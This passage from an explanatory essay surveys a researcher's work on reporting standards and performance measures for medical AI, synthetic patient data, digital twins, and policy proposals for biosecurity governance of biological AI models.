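|---|---|
| Population, data source and selection of patients | 100% for each |
| Age | 60% |
| Sex | 37.5% |
| Race | 15% |
| Ethnicity | 15% |
| Socioeconomic status | 7.5% |
| Handling of missing data | 32.5% |
| Testing on data from another setting | 97.5% |
| Sharing of code and data | 52.5% |

The missing ages are a serious gap in research on children, since a model that works for teenagers may fail for toddlers. The 97.5% for outside testing is less impressive than it looks, because thirty of the studies used an existing language model without further training, so almost any test on a hospital's records probably counted as data from another setting. Only one study met every item, and Yair Bannett, one of the reviewers, had led it.

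Other reviews have used MINIMAR in the same way, including *Machine Learning for Predicting Stroke Risk Stratification Using Multiomics Data*. The EQUATOR Network lists it in a widely used library of reporting guidelines, on the page *MINIMAR (MINimum Information for Medical AI Reporting)*. The checklist was originally meant for researchers to consult while writing their own papers, but it is harder to tell how many do.

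One objection is that there are too many such lists. Crossnohere, Elsaid and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, compared 14 sets of guidance, eight of them reporting checklists. They found a lot of overlapping advice about developing models and much less about monitoring them once hospitals use them. Four of the 14 discussed openness at that later stage, and MINIMAR was not one of them.

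A more basic objection is that good reporting doesn't make a model safe. Researchers could complete all 21 items for a model that harms patients. Huang and colleagues said they were using MINIMAR to measure how complete the reporting was, not the quality of the research. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* added its own scoring system for rigour and clinical relevance.

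Hernandez-Boussard and her co-authors had anticipated some of these criticisms. They called MINIMAR a "starting point", meant to contribute to larger efforts to write reporting standards, and described it as one necessary step towards judging whether medical AI is ethical and effective. This is a fair answer on safety, since they never claimed that disclosure was enough. It answers the complaint about overlap less well, because researchers still have to choose a checklist, and a later paper that she co-authored recommends a different one, TRIPOD+AI.

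### How to tell whether a model is any good

Even when researchers report their results in full, they may choose a misleading measure of success. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by assessing 32 measures. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Ben Van Calster and Ewout Steyerberg, who specialise in clinical prediction models, wrote the draft. Hernandez-Boussard, one of the 14 authors, had worked with both on a 2023 article about validating such models.

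Their example was ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The authors tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and divided the measures into five domains:

- **Discrimination** is how well a model ranks patients, which is what the AUC measures. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.
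- **Calibration** is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. ADNEX's predictions added up to about 353 cancers, well short of the actual 434, so its risks were too low.
- **Overall performance** combines the first two by measuring how far each prediction was from the outcome.
- **Classification** is how often the model puts patients on the right side of a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX was right for 79% of the women.
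- **Clinical utility** is whether decisions improve once the harm of each kind of mistake has its proper weight.

A model can do well in one domain and badly in another. Suppose a model correctly gives three women risks of 6%, 15% and 40%, and a programming error doubles them to 12%, 30% and 80%. The order is the same, so the AUC doesn't change. But of every 100 women with a prediction of 80%, only 40 would have cancer. The first woman's prediction is also now above the 10% cut-off, so she might have a bigger operation than she needs. So AUC, the measure Parthipan and colleagues used for their pain model, can't show on its own that a model's predictions are accurate.

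A model's clinical utility depends on what doctors would do without it. If surgeons gave all 894 women advanced surgery, they would treat every cancer but overtreat 460 women. If they followed ADNEX with a 10% cut-off, they would spare 296 of those women the bigger operation, but 20 women with cancer would get conservative surgery. A 10% cut-off implies that undertreating one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, so sparing 296 women offsets undertreating about 33 cancers. Since only 20 would be undertreated, the net benefit is equivalent to treating about 13 more cancers properly. That is modest for a model with such a high AUC, though it would be larger if doctors worried more about unnecessary surgery.

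The authors applied two criteria to each measure. First, the correct probabilities should get the best score on average, so that a worse model can't score higher. Second, a measure should either leave out the consequences of mistakes or weigh them properly. Only F1 failed both. It doesn't count the patients whom a model correctly clears, who matter a great deal when the alternative is surgery.

ADNEX is an example of the first problem. Its predictions were too low, and when the authors corrected them, the model missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Most of the summary measures of classification got worse even though the predictions had become more accurate, because those measures don't account for how much more harmful a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

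Half of the 40 paediatric studies reported accuracy and 30% reported F1. Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on either measure. Hernandez-Boussard's group used F1 in 2019 to check a program that searched doctors' notes for depression. The criticism applies less clearly there, since the program was finding information in text rather than recommending treatment.

For models that guide treatment, the authors recommend the AUC, a plot comparing predicted with actual risks, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the predictions for patients with and without the disease.

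### Artificial patients and "synthetic trust"

All these measures require data from real patients, which are often scarce or confidential. Some researchers therefore use synthetic data, which are computer-generated records designed to resemble real ones. In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warned against relying too heavily on such data. Arman Koul is at Stanford's medical school, and Deborah Duran is at the US National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities.

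They define synthetic trust as unwarranted confidence in a model trained on artificial data that arises when people assume the data preserve the medical facts and diversity of real populations. Their example is a researcher who generates 1,000 patient records from data on ten Native American people.

The extra records add no new information about Native Americans. If five of the ten have high blood pressure, the uncertainty about that 50% figure is roughly 30 percentage points either way, but an analyst who treats the 1,000 records as real people would calculate about three points. Rare conditions may also disappear from the data. If an illness affects 3% of a population, there is about a 74% chance that none of the ten people has it, and a generator trained only on them would then have no examples of it. Hernandez-Boussard had described a similar problem in 1999 with mutations missing from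 the p53 database.

Synthetic records can also fail to protect privacy, one of the main reasons for using them. If the original dataset is small, the generator may reproduce an unusual combination of traits that identifies a real person. Making the records less like the originals reduces this risk but makes them less useful for research. If developers repeatedly train models on other models' output, the rare cases gradually disappear.

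The article proposes safeguards for three stages:

1. When researchers generate the data, they should document the method, the gaps and the ratio of artificial to real records. Clinicians should look for implausible patients.
2. When developers build a model, they should test it on real data and check that it has kept the variety of the real population.
3. When a hospital uses the model, staff should compare its accuracy on real patients with its earlier results, and measure the risk that someone could identify a patient. They should also flag predictions that rely mostly on synthetic information.

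The authors suggest some numerical limits, such as a drop of no more than 5% in the share of cases a model detects in under-represented groups. They offer these as examples, with no experiment to show that they are the right limits. The last safeguard may also be difficult to apply, because a model blends what it learns from all its training records, and it isn't obvious how to measure how much the artificial ones contributed to a given prediction.

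Supporters of synthetic data also have a reasonable case. *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data* points out that privacy rules and scattered records already keep some patients, including those with rare diseases, out of research. Koul and colleagues accept that synthetic records have clear advantages when hospitals can't share real ones. The two sides differ most over rare diseases, where real data are hardest to get and a generator has the fewest cases to learn from.

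### Medical digital twins

A medical digital twin is a computer model of an individual patient, updated with that patient's data. Doctors could use it to test a treatment before giving it to the patient. An item on the Stanford Division of Computational Medicine's *News & Announcements* page features Hernandez-Boussard and her colleague Olivier Gevaert. It describes digital twins as already transforming health care, but doesn't identify a working twin that either of them has built. This part of her work is better treated as a proposal until there is evidence of a twin in use.

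Testing a digital twin would be harder than testing ADNEX. Surgeons can eventually find out whether a tumour was malignant, but if a twin predicts that a patient will do better on drug A than on drug B, the patient usually takes only one, so nobody sees what the other would have done. Van Calster and colleagues left predictions of this kind out of their guidance.

### Biosecurity

Hernandez-Boussard also co-wrote the paper on Evo, the predecessor of the DNA model Evo 2. Such models could help scientists develop medicines, but future ones might also help someone design a dangerous virus. She has joined a group of researchers proposing rules to prevent this. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and Jassi Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, have led the work.

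In *AI and biosecurity*, a *Science* article from August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues called for governments to make safety evaluations mandatory for the most advanced biological AI models. Hernandez-Boussard was eighth of ten authors, and Steven Asch, her co-author on the pain studies, was seventh. The group proposed that a US agency be able to order an independent evaluation before a model's release and require safety measures if necessary. The rules would apply to both companies and universities, but only to models trained with enormous computing power or on especially sensitive data. The authors didn't expect the models of 2024 to pose substantial risks.

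Some scientists think this is unnecessary because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes the DNA. They think governments need only ensure that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders. Bloomfield and colleagues supported compulsory screening but replied that no country yet required it by law. They also argued that determined people could get around it, so governments needed both protections.

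Evaluation before release also has a weakness, because a developer's precautions may not last if the data left out of training are freely available. Evo's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, then published the model for anyone to download. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans, although those viruses were benign.

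The group's next proposal was therefore about data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) recommended restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost everything else open. Hernandez-Boussard was ninth of its twelve authors. Bloomfield was first and Pannu was last, the usual place for a senior author. The proposal builds on an earlier appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI, which more than 100 researchers had endorsed. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) incorrectly reported that they had endorsed the proposal itself.

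*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a related paper on which Hernandez-Boussard was seventh of nine authors, gives more detail about how the system would work. It sorts data into five levels, with no restrictions on the lowest, which includes the vast majority of biological data. For the most sensitive new data, approved scientists would work inside a secure computer system and take away only results that had passed a check. Medical researchers already use such systems to study confidential patient records. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

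NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says it is an open question how much data such rules would have to cover. The authors themselves say that their categories need more testing, since a model might learn dangerous skills from data that seem harmless. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, object more generally to policies that concentrate on risk, and want governments to invest in the technology's benefits too. The data proposal partly addresses this by asking Congress to fund the secure systems so that small laboratories can use them.

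The proposal would face a harder problem in an epidemic. A University of Virginia researcher admires it but points out in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that it might have restricted much of the early coronavirus research. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using the data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

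Bloomfield and colleagues had proposed an exception for this, which would lift restrictions during an outbreak. The Virginia researcher replies that a panel would have had to invoke it in January, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. An exception that took effect automatically when health authorities reported an unfamiliar disease would avoid most of that delay, but it would also release the data before anyone knew how dangerous the data were.
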